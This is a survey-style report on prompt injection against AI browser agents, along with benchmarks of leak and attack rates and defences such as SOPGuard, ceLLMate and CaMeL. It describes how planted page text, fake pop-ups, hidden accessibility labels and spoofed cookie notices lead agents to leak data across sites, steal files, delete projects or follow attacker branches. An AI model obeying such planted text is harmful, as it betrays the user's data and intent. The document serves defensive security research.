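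Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read a frame from another origin and act on a page. If planted text can also steer the agent, an attacker can use these two abilities to bypass the same-origin policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the attack on Atlas, where an instruction on the outer page led the agent to copy the frame's contents into a form that sent them to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing data from the outer page. The reverse attack is more worrying because sites with private data usually restrict other pages from framing them, whereas ordinary pages often contain frames from advertisers.

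The same simple instruction failed on Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, whose models refused to follow text on the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner weren't trying to write strong attacks, so these refusals are little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. They also ran Claude for Chrome with its "Act without asking" setting on. Claude can run its own JavaScript inside any page, which gives a successful attacker more control than clicking and typing would. In a demonstration, Claude altered a page on instructions from a frame of another origin, but only after the user confirmed.

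The companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave substantive responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, and Anthropic and Firefox hadn't replied when the paper appeared. The paper also lists Perplexity as not having replied, but the University of Washington's own account says Perplexity declined the report. Neither source describes a fix by any vendor. Some products did change during the tests. Chrome gained the ability to type into pages, and Atlas in ordinary mode stopped including framed text, which it had sometimes done in early trials. The table therefore describes the products as of early 2026 and may not match current versions.

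### How often agents carry data across

OpenAI's objection has some force, because one demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. Wang and colleagues (June 2026) measured this with a benchmark, SOPBench. The agent first handles private data for the user on a source page, such as a bank or an email account. It then visits a second page, the sink, for another harmless task. An attacker has planted a request there for the data from the first page. SOPBench pairs ten kinds of source with five kinds of sink, for 50 combinations. It uses invented data on imitation sites.

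Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas had to be operated by hand, so each combination got three runs, for a total of 150 per browser and model pair. The published results add up to leaks in 99 of 150 runs (66%) for Atlas with GPT-5.5, 92 (61%) for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 (67%) for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leak rates varied widely by type of sink, with Atlas leaking in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms and 12 of 30 on GitHub issues. This may be because an attacker who owns a form controls the whole page, and people expect a form to ask for personal details.

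Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS, an open-source browser, 100 times per combination. With GPT-5.4, it leaked banking data to an imitation Reddit page in 27% of runs when the attackers' text was written by hand, and in 65% when another model refined the text over repeated attempts. These figures exclude partial leaks, because a leak counted only when the written data exactly matched what the attacker had asked for. The models are several months old, and later ones may resist such attacks better.

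These leaks can happen without frames or access to several tabs. In the Washington tests, Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read other tabs, but it carried data from one page to the next in its history. A developer who blocked only frames and tabs would still allow leaks through the history.

Wang and colleagues also report violations without any attacker, though this claim is more debatable. BrowserOS summarised a page that contained a frame from another origin and wrote the summary into a text box on the outer page, copying the frame's data in every run. But the user had asked for a summary of the whole page, and some users would want the frame included. Wang and colleagues saw no such violations when the agent visited clean pages one after the other.

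The SOPGuard defence labels the text an agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. Anything the agent derives from that text, such as an average of several bank balances, inherits the labels of all its inputs. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin, and if any differ, it pauses and asks the user.

The difficult part is deciding which earlier text went into a new sentence. SOPGuard asks the model to identify the origins of that text, because attaching every origin the agent has visited would cause constant interruptions. Wang and colleagues scored the answers by dividing the number of origins in both the predicted and true sets by the number in at least one of them. If the text came only from the bank and the model named both the bank and the email site, the score is 0.5. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to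 ten origins, and GPT-5.4 mini scored lower.

In BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero, added 2.07% to 5.79% to the time per task and had no detectable effect on how many tasks the agent completed. Wang and colleagues treat any transfer that the user approves as authorised, so this result doesn't measure whether users would notice a bad one. The labels also depend on the model's judgement, which an attacker can try to mislead. Attacks designed to mislead it raised the violation rate only slightly in a sample of 100 cases, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

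### Containing the agent

Sandboxing, or running a program within limits it can't remove, is one way to apply least privilege. The simplest sandbox is a separate machine or browser profile. An agent that compares prices in a profile with no logins can't read the user's email, even if a page contains instructions to do so. Atlas's Agent Mode can similarly run without the user's cookies. Each login the user adds weakens this protection, and many tasks people want done need at least one.

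A site allowlist lets the agent stay logged in to the user's accounts but limits which sites it may visit. The list has to apply to every request the browser sends, however the agent reached the site. In early trials by Meng and colleagues, a rule that stopped an agent from navigating straight to Hacker News didn't keep it out, because the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. An allowlist also can't protect the user from hostile text on an allowed site, such as a GitHub issue or product review written by a stranger.

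Chrome restricts its agent with a refined form of allowlist. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google's Chrome security team named indirect prompt injection as the main new threat to agentic browsers. Its defenses include Agent Origin Sets, which divide the sites relevant to a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also act. Google says data from this limited set "can only be passed on to the writable origins" (quoted in Dataconomy, *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents*, 2025). For an online purchase, the agent might read a review site and act only in the shop.

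This is looser than the same-origin policy because data can flow between any readable site and any writable one in the set. That difference may be why Chrome with Gemini still read a frame from another origin in the Washington tests, about seven weeks after Google's announcement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant and whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

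Scoped credentials limit what the agent may do on a site. Many services issue access tokens with a scope that lets a calendar program, for example, read appointments but not delete them. Websites rarely offer this for ordinary browser sessions, where the cookie usually grants all of the user's permissions. Scopes also help less if the agent can open the consent screen and approve wider ones itself, as in *The Agent Clicks Approve*.

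### Policing requests instead of clicks

Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate to provide something like scopes for browser sessions. They argue that a click reveals too little about what an agent is doing to base a rule on it. A rule that allows a click at the point (246, 1023) is useless, because that point may hold "Read" on one page and "Delete" on the next, and buttons may move with the size of the screen. An agent can also reach the same result by many routes.

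When a click changes something on a website, the browser normally sends an HTTP request to the site's server. The request to place an Amazon order differs from the request to view the cart, whichever button the agent pressed, so CeLLMate checks the requests. It is a Chrome extension that runs outside the model and works with any agent that uses the browser.

The site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches each kind of request to a named action such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder. Developers, company administrators or other trusted maintainers write policies that allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition, such as an order total of at most $50. A language model then picks the smallest set of policies that covers the user's request, and the user confirms the choice. The model's only inputs at this stage are the user's request and the policy descriptions, so text on a hostile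 page can't influence the selection.

An agent limited to orders under $50 could place two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one. Amazon doesn't include the order total in the request, and ceLLMate has to read it from the checkout page. Meng and colleagues say that the system never relies on the interface to interpret actions, but this spending limit does rely on the page for the total. ceLLMate may check an old total if the agent orders before the page has updated, so Meng and colleagues slow the agent down to prevent this.

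CeLLMate tests the selection step on 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites, rewritten so that each names its site and its limits. Three models picked the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and type of site. Filling in the numbers was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that needed them, Claude Opus 4.5 got both the policies and the numbers right 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 84% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%. Real requests are often vaguer than these. CeLLMate refuses access when a request is too vague, which is safe but leaves the user without a working agent.

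Meng and colleagues tested CeLLMate against attacks on GitLab. They assumed the worst case, an agent entirely under the attacker's control, and wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out the attacker's goals, such as stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue or upvote it. The selected policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and CeLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

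All 12 goals required an action that the policies forbade, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't estimate what share of real attacks it would stop. The goals came from the WASP benchmark, which has 21. Meng and colleagues left out the other nine, which are on Reddit, because they mostly involve phishing or harassment in comments, and a policy that allows commenting wouldn't block those.

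ceLLMate added a modest delay. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% more), and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries (15% more). An agent usually spends far longer than this added time waiting for its model to respond.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Someone has to write a sitemap for each site and update it when the site changes. Meng and colleagues built the GitLab sitemap, which covered 51 functions, by hand. They argue that developers already maintain similar files for search engines and browser security, and have a reason to protect their users. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the approach burdens developers and works only if the policies are correct. If the sitemap omits an action, the user has to rely on the model again. CeLLMate also doesn't cover WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live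 updates, and it assumes that the agent can't open local files or change browser settings.

Many actions in desktop applications never produce a web request, so rules for them have to be enforced elsewhere. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) presents CSAgent, which attaches rules to an application's functions. For an agent that works through the screen, a function corresponds to an interaction with an element such as a button or a setting. The same function may be appropriate for one request and dangerous for another, so CSAgent groups its rules by the user's likely intent. Developers, or language models assisting them, write the rules before the agent runs, so the rules are already fixed when an attacker's text appears. However, this requires them to anticipate what users will ask for.

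### A task that needs both email and a bank

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber's invoice in their email and pay it from their bank account. The agent needs access to both accounts to do this, so least privilege can only limit what it does in each. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, including banks, which removes the risk but also prevents the payment. Chrome instead requires the user's approval before the agent enters a banking site, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*.

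| Where | What the task needs | What least privilege can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Finding and reading the invoice | Sending, forwarding and deleting mail, changing settings |
| Bank | One payment up to a set amount | Further or larger payments, loans, changes to contact details |
| Other sites | Nothing | All access |

Under these limits, for example, an instruction hidden in an email can't make the agent send bank statements to a stranger, because the agent can't send mail or open another site. The models that chose ceLLMate's policies also identified the right pair of sites in at least 99% of requests that named two sites. Software could therefore set up much of this automatically if banks and email providers published the necessary sitemaps.

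An attacker can still send an email that imitates the plumber's invoice and gives a different account number. The agent reads it and makes one payment within the limit, both of which the task requires. CeLLMate would let every request through, because it doesn't track whether text from a stranger influenced a permitted action. SOPGuard would pause the payment, because the account number came from the email site and is going to the bank. But it would show the same warning for the genuine invoice, so the user would have to know the plumber's account number to tell the two apart.

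Splitting the work between two runs of the agent removes a little more of the risk. One run could read the email without access to the bank and return only a name, an amount and an account number. A second run could then make the payment without seeing the email, so a hidden instruction would never reach the run that can spend money. Designs with isolated planners develop this idea further. Even with this split, an attacker could still redirect the payment by putting their own account number in the email.

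A stricter rule could allow payments only to people the user has paid before. This would block payment of the false invoice if the user had paid the plumber before and the bank matched account numbers as well as names. For a new plumber, it would also block the genuine payment until the user confirmed the account number another way, such as by phone.

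## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The plumber's false invoice misleads the agent with a wrong fact. An attacker could also put an instruction in the email, such as to forward the user's bank statements, and the agent might follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the user's computer or the model.

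Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define the attack using the three kinds of text that a model receives:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

When the model chooses an action, its context consists of the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as web pages, emails and tool outputs. The model should follow the system prompt and the user's message, and treat the data only as information. In an indirect injection, the attacker's text is in the data, and the attack succeeds if the model acts on that text against the developer's rules or the user's intent. In a direct injection, the attacker types the user's message.

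### Jailbreaks, phishing and manipulative design

A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to get something the model was trained to refuse. An injection can ask for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email, which is an attack only because the user didn't ask for it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little against many injections. Damianakis and Psounis note that jailbreaks and injections overlap, since planted text can also ask for forbidden content.

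Phishing deceives a person into giving up a password or money. The same trick can work on an agent, and *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats this social engineering of web agents as a distinct attack. Manipulative design works through the layout, such as a large "Accept" button and a tiny "Decline" link, and the company that runs the site may be responsible for it. *Harness Matters* (2026) similarly distinguishes injection, which embeds harmful instructions in a page, from deceptive design, which manipulates the page's layout and the sequence of steps.

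*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses pop-ups that say the session has expired and ask the visitor to sign in again. The button leads to the attacker's page, but the screenshot doesn't show its destination. The paper calls this visual prompt injection, though it is arguably closer to phishing, because the text doesn't contradict the user's request and only claims that it needs one more step, as genuine websites often do. A model that had learned to reject obvious commands from strangers could still click the button.

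An attacker can also hijack an agent without any misleading text. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported on four attacks that separate research teams had published within about ten days. In one, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome ran any of nine built-in tasks after a click but didn't check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude for Chrome then read the data silently. The fault was in the harness, and training the model to distrust web pages wouldn't fix it, because the request appeared to come from the user.

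### One stream for instructions and data

A database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, which keeps it from running the name as a command. For a language model, the harness joins the system prompt, the user's message and the page into one sequence, and any part of that sequence can influence the next action. The harness marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing in the software enforces this ranking. Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data.

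The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page. A supplier's portal may say "Choose a month, then press Download", and the agent has to do that to get the invoice. It has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request, and it can judge wrongly. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) found that many agents began to follow planted text claiming, for instance, that they had to delete a whole project before they could post a comment.

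An attacker's other routes depend on the agent's observation channel. If the agent uses screenshots, the text has to be legible to the model but not to people. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which Perplexity's Comet read text too faint for people to notice, and an attack whose instructions appeared only after software had shrunk the image. Many harnesses shrink screenshots before passing them to the model, so a user looking at the full-size page would see nothing wrong. An attacker may not even need words, since Wang and colleagues describe attacks that adjust an image's pixels until the screenshot steers the agent toward the attacker's task.

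Instructions can also be hidden in a page's structure. *DoomArena* (2025) tested banner ads with instructions in the descriptions written for screen readers, which people don't see but an agent that reads the accessibility tree does. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) adds that agents take button names from the same attributes that hold these descriptions, so an attacker can change what a button appears to be to the agent without changing how it looks to the user.

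Instructions placed in a link's address are not clearly more or less dangerous than instructions in plain view. Evtimov and colleagues tested both on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working from screenshots. The agent strayed from the user's task in 81% of tests with the link and 26% with plain text, but it completed the attacker's goal in none of the tests with the link and 7.1% of those with plain text. They suggest that the screenshot may not have shown the whole address, so the agent followed the link without learning what the attacker wanted.

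### How often the attacks work

WASP runs agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The attacker can open issues, write posts and comment on either, but can't create pop-ups or change the page. The user asks for something simple, such as an upvote, while the attacker tries to get the agent to do something like delete a project or change the account's email address. Combining 21 attacker goals with two user requests and two ways of planting the instructions gives 84 tests.

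Evtimov and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether the agent had strayed from the user's task, and a script to check whether the attacker had achieved the final goal. The agents strayed in 16% to 86% of tests but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates on both measures. Weaker models that strayed were more likely to get lost or return to the user's task before finishing the attack, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". The tests gave the attacker a considerable advantage because the planted text mentioned what the user had asked for. Without that mention, Claude 3.7 Sonnet strayed in 32% of tests instead of 50%.

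These models are now old, and later results show that an agent's incompetence provides little protection. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects a virtual desktop to copies of a cloud storage service, a forum and a chat program. The user asks the agent to find instructions online and carry them out on the computer, for example to install software. The attacker adds text where any visitor could type, and tries to make the agent steal files, damage data or stop a service. The benchmark pairs each of nine user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals and has four variants of each pair, for a total of 864 tests.

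In the main experiment, the agent started on the page that contained the injection. Each test had three runs, and an attack counted as successful if a script detected the harm after any run. An AI judge separately recorded whether the agent had tried to carry out the attack.

| Agent | Attempted the attack | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
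| Operator, with every confirmation approved | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with a careful user | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Claude tried to steal files in about half of the theft tests on the storage service and the forum but never succeeded. It succeeded in 27% of the theft tests on the chat program, where sending a file is easier. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may also trust a direct message more than a public comment.

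They then ran agents, including newer models, from the beginning of the task on 50 of the tests where attacks had worked best. Attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83%. Manual inspection showed that the newer models more often reached the planted text and followed its instructions. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, the rate fell to 50%. It recognised the injection in 25 of the 50 tests, compared with three for Opus 4.5, but the attack succeeded in all the others. These tests were chosen for their high risk, so a typical user's risk should be much lower. Anthropic has released several models since.

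*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* lists 20 attacks, including some that scammers originally designed for people. The study implements 18 and tests 14 on four models from several companies, and reports that the attacks reproduced across all four. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a more dangerous form. The study's breadth is useful because a developer who tests only for planted commands would miss the scams.

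The most recent comparable benchmark is Zhang and colleagues' AdaptiveVPI, from November 2026. It places one of six pop-ups over pictures of ten real websites, including Amazon and the BBC. The pop-ups ask the agent to verify that it's human, sign in, or accept notifications or a browser extension. Clicking the button leads to a file download, a sign-in form or a permission page. The attacker knows how the defence works and has up to ten rounds to rewrite the pop-up using the defence's feedback. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that worked from screenshots alone and against agents that also had a list of page elements.

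The main agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, is a small open model that clicked on the original, unadapted pop-ups in 89% to 92% of runs without a defence. Most of the 92% therefore reflects how easily this model clicks on pop-ups. The pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the large commercial models that most browser-agent users rely on.

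### Why the success rates can't be compared

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal, as that test defines it. Tests differ in nearly every part of this definition.

| Test | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | Issues, posts and comments | Straying from the task, or completing the attacker's goal | 16–86% strayed, 0–17% completed |
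| RedTeamCUA | Comments, messages and shared files | Harm in at least one of three runs | 7.6–66.2% |
| *WAAA!* | Web pages, including scams made for people | The attack reproduces on a model | 14 attacks tested on four models |
| AdaptiveVPI | A pop-up and the page behind it, with ten rounds of feedback | A download, text typed into the sign-in page, or consent, before any alarm | About 92% |

Attack success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet vary widely with these choices. Attackers completed their goals in 3.6% of tests in WASP and 42.9% in RedTeamCUA. On RedTeamCUA's 50 high-risk tests, they succeeded 100% of the time when Claude started at the injection and 50% when it had to navigate there itself. All four figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could think the model was nearly safe or completely defenceless.

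The number of runs alone can make a large difference to the reported success rate. Counting an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs is Pass@3 from the attacker's side. If the runs were independent, Claude's 42.9% would correspond to about 17% per run, and Operator's 7.6% to about 2.6%. If the runs always had the same outcome, the per-run rates would equal the reported ones. The published average doesn't show where the true rate falls between these extremes.

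How a study defines harm matters just as much. With one defence, agents that worked from screenshots reached the attacker's page in 77% of the runs that had one, but never interacted with it. Zhang and colleagues still recorded a 24% attack success rate for that defence, because some pop-ups started a download immediately. They also set a low bar for sign-in attacks, which succeed if the agent types any text into the form, even an invented username. Operator's 7.6% rate assumes that the user refuses whenever Operator asks about a suspicious step. The rate is four times as high if the user always agrees.

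### Defences in and around the model

Developers can train a model to resist injections by giving it tasks that contain planted instructions and rewarding it for completing the user's task without acting on those instructions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains the model to give the system prompt the highest priority and tool outputs, including web pages, the lowest. Meta SecAlign is an open model trained with a similar aim.

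Training models to resist these instructions has had mixed results. In WASP, o1 had been trained on the instruction hierarchy and received web pages only as tool outputs, but it still strayed from its task in 58% or 86% of tests, depending on how the developers labelled their own instructions. On RedTeamCUA's 50 high-risk tests, Meta SecAlign followed the attacker's instructions about half the time. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is more encouraging. Liao and colleagues attribute it to more advanced defences, although their test can't separate the effect of training from other changes in the model.

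An easier defense is to add a warning to the system prompt. On the WASP benchmark, this roughly halved how often GPT-4o strayed from its task, from 32% to 17%, but made little difference to Claude. Zhang and colleagues found that three such warnings didn't help against their pop-up attacks.

An input classifier is a separate model that checks the page or screenshot and can stop the run before the agent acts. Liao and colleagues tried versions of two such tools, and the best detected only 30% of their injections. In AdaptiveVPI, three classifiers flagged none of the original attack pages. Several defences stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious task openly, so these defences had probably learned to recognise the wording of earlier attacks.

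After Zhang and colleagues retrained one classifier on their own attack pages, it stopped every original attack but also raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent. It seems to have learned to block pop-ups in general. The result also doesn't show that the retrained classifier would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

Even a small rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan that found over 12,000 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. A classifier that caught every injection but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages would raise about a thousand false alarms for each real attack, and users would soon ignore its warnings.

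#### Automated attackers

Developers also use software to search for attacks before outsiders find them. In automated red teaming, a model writes an injection, an agent encounters it in a test environment, and the attacking model revises the text based on what the agent did. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, describes a system that also chooses where on a site to plant the text. Some earlier tools needed a person to specify the page, the location and the instructions.

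Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections, rewarding it whenever an attack works. This improves the attacking model itself, rather than only revising one injection. OpenAI has described hardening ChatGPT Atlas with an attacker trained this way. The developer can then train the agent on the successful attacks and train the attacker against the improved agent.

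*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a separate study in which an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 with the instruction hierarchy, and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a developer tests an agent with a weak attacker and finds nothing, that is very little evidence that the agent is secure.

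Even a strong attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the possible injections. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, and working injections tend to reuse a few methods, such as imitating a higher authority or inventing a reason to comply. But a search that makes small changes to known attacks can miss an entire method. When an automated attacker stops finding new attacks, the agent may have improved, or the search may be missing attacks that still work.

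#### Reading a developer's own figures

Developers report their own injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Evtimov and colleagues complain that companies often don't release the tests behind these figures, so outsiders can't repeat them. The figures are most useful for comparing one company's successive models on the same test. To judge the risk in a particular deployment, a buyer also needs to know:

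- whether the model was operating a browser or a desktop, or only calling tools;
- how many attempts the attacker had for each goal;
- whether the attacker could adapt to the defences;
- whether the classifiers and confirmations were the same as in the product on sale.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose a system card reports that 1% of attempts succeed. If an attacker makes k independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

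1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 attempts it is about 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the true figure can be much lower or higher. Suppose an attacker has a hundred injections, one of which always works while the others never do. The average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, while one who sends each injection once is certain to succeed. Real injections are less extreme, but Liao and colleagues found that some attacks worked in all three runs.

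Attackers can also get past a defence by revising attacks that fail. SnapGuard, one of the defences in AdaptiveVPI, held the original pop-ups to a 16% success rate against agents that could see page elements. After at most ten rounds of revision, the pop-ups succeeded 81% of the time in new runs. An attacker can test revisions on a private copy of an agent and send only the finished attack to the target. The results on Gemma and Muse suggest that the copy doesn't need to use the same model.

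Defenders can learn too. An email provider may block a sender after the first few attempts, and a developer that notices a new attack can update every copy of its agent. Because both sides can adapt, the risk after release may be higher or lower than the attack success rate measured beforehand.

### Whether a low rate is good enough

When OpenAI announced a Lockdown Mode for Atlas, it said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. Damianakis and Psounis report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position, and they describe broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

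A useful agent has to read text from strangers and sometimes act on it. It uses learned judgement to tell good instructions from bad ones. That judgement is sometimes wrong, and attackers can choose the cases it has to judge. This is a convincing argument that the failure rate won't reach zero for agents built like today's, but it doesn't show how low the rate could go.

One reply is that the success rate of these attacks doesn't have to be zero. People fall for scams every day, but few would argue that they shouldn't have email or bank accounts. Banks reduce the harm by limiting payments, watching for unusual ones and refunding some losses. An agent that fell for fewer scams than its user would arguably make that user safer.

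A rough calculation supports this reply for ordinary browsing. If an agent reads 50 pages a day and one in 100,000 contains an injection, it will encounter one about every five and a half years. If 1% of injections work, attackers would hijack about one user in 550 each year. Among a million users, that is still about 1,800 hijacks a year, though many would do little damage. The estimate also assumes that attackers place injections at random, when they are more likely to put them in inboxes, product reviews and support forums, where agents work. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

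The comparison with human fraud also has limits, because millions of users may have the same model. An injection that works on one agent will probably work on many others, whereas a scam that fools one person may not fool the next. An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone notices. In a browser, it can carry data between sites that the same-origin policy normally keeps apart.

Whether a rate of successful attacks is tolerable therefore depends on how much damage a hijacked agent could do with its permissions. Damianakis and Psounis describe a working assumption among practitioners that even a well-behaved model can't make an agent safe if the agent has access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant usually has all three, so its owner needs to remove one or use a design that keeps text from strangers away from the part of the system that decides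 what to do.

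## Designs that separate planning from untrusted content

Training and classifiers make an agent less likely to obey a stranger's text, but they leave the decision to a model that has read the text. An architectural defence moves part of that decision to ordinary code, or to a second model that never sees the text. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Models can't reliably tell instructions from data.
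2. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet.
3. The agent holds real permissions, so a wrong action can do real harm.

If all three hold, the agent will sometimes obey an attacker, attackers will look for chances to make this happen, and the consequences will matter. An agent's safety should therefore not depend on the model's judgement alone.

Models still confuse instructions with data, though Claude Opus 4.6 did so less often than Opus 4.5. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he knows of no reliable way to prevent this. The argument for separating planning from untrusted content holds as long as the failure rate is above zero, and OpenAI itself doubts that the rate will ever reach zero.

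The evidence that attackers can adapt is stronger. For example, Zhang and colleagues' revised pop-ups got past a defence that had stopped most of the originals. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. He is assuming a determined attacker who can try many times. Someone who plants a single message in one forum will usually succeed no more often than the average rate.

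Whether the agent holds real permissions depends on the deployment, and for an agent with no logins a sandbox may be protection enough.

The argument doesn't show that training is useless, nor does it show that any design can stop attacks and still let the agent work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Each design has to be tested to measure how much useful work the agent can no longer do.

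### How CaMeL works

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. It stores its answer under a name, such as "email summary 1", and the privileged model can use that name to show the user the answer without reading it.

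If an assistant with this design handles a plumber's emailed invoice, an instruction hidden in the email can't make it forward bank statements. But the quarantined model still extracts the account number from the email, so the email can redirect the payment by supplying a different number. The same is true when the work is split between two runs of one agent.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this weakness in four steps:

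1. The privileged model, or planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from an email, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
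4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program protects the control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, because the planner wrote it before any untrusted content arrived. The tags protect the data flow, meaning which values go into those actions. In the plumber example, the account number carries the tag of the email it came from, so a policy can pause the payment. The same policy would also pause payment of the genuine invoice, a problem SOPGuard shares.

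Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's conclusion that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because of this work and partly because people who are constantly asked for approval start agreeing to everything. He is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and says he still struggles with them after two decades in the field.

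### Why screens strain this design

CaMeL's planner can write a call that sends an email to a given recipient before it observes anything, because the call does the same thing in any context. But the effect of a click depends on the page, so the planner can't choose where to click until it observes the screen, and a policy can't determine what the click will do.

To learn what a button does, a defence has to read the page around it. That page may contain the attacker's text, so reading it can expose the defence to the attack it is meant to stop. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls this the "web entanglement problem".

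Some tasks can't be planned in advance. In RedTeamCUA's tasks, the steps are in the untrusted text, so a planner that never sees that text can't include them in its plan.

### Planning every branch in advance

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from the screen. It argues that although a screen can be in endlessly many states, the ones likely at any given step are few enough to list. Before the agent looks at anything, the planner writes a complete program with a branch for each situation it expects.

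NOVA is a way of writing these programs. At each step, the program has a quarantined vision model describe the screen. A second call checks whether that description meets an expectation, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch before the program clicks or types. For a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates. The planner never sees the description, the answer or the coordinates.

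The resulting programs average 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five calls and four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, a test where agents call named tools for email, banking and similar work. About half of a computer-use plan never runs, because it covers situations that don't arise, but the extra branches greatly improve success. A small agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts when the planner had general instructions, and 35 with NOVA.

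#### What the plan guarantees

Text on a page can't add a step to the plan or change the conditions between steps. If the plan contains no step that deletes a file, no injection can make the agent decide to delete one. The user can also inspect the whole plan before it runs, which isn't possible with an agent that chooses each action as it goes.

The guarantee covers only control flow. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data-flow policies, partly because enforcing a policy about clicks would require knowing what is under the pointer. An attacker can therefore still deceive the vision model, whose answers determine which branch runs and where each click lands. They call this attack branch steering.

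In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Plans routinely include a step that looks for such a notice and clicks it. The vision model found the advertisement, the program clicked it, and the agent arrived at a site the attacker chose, even though every action was in the plan. If the plan's next step is to type a password, the agent could type it there.

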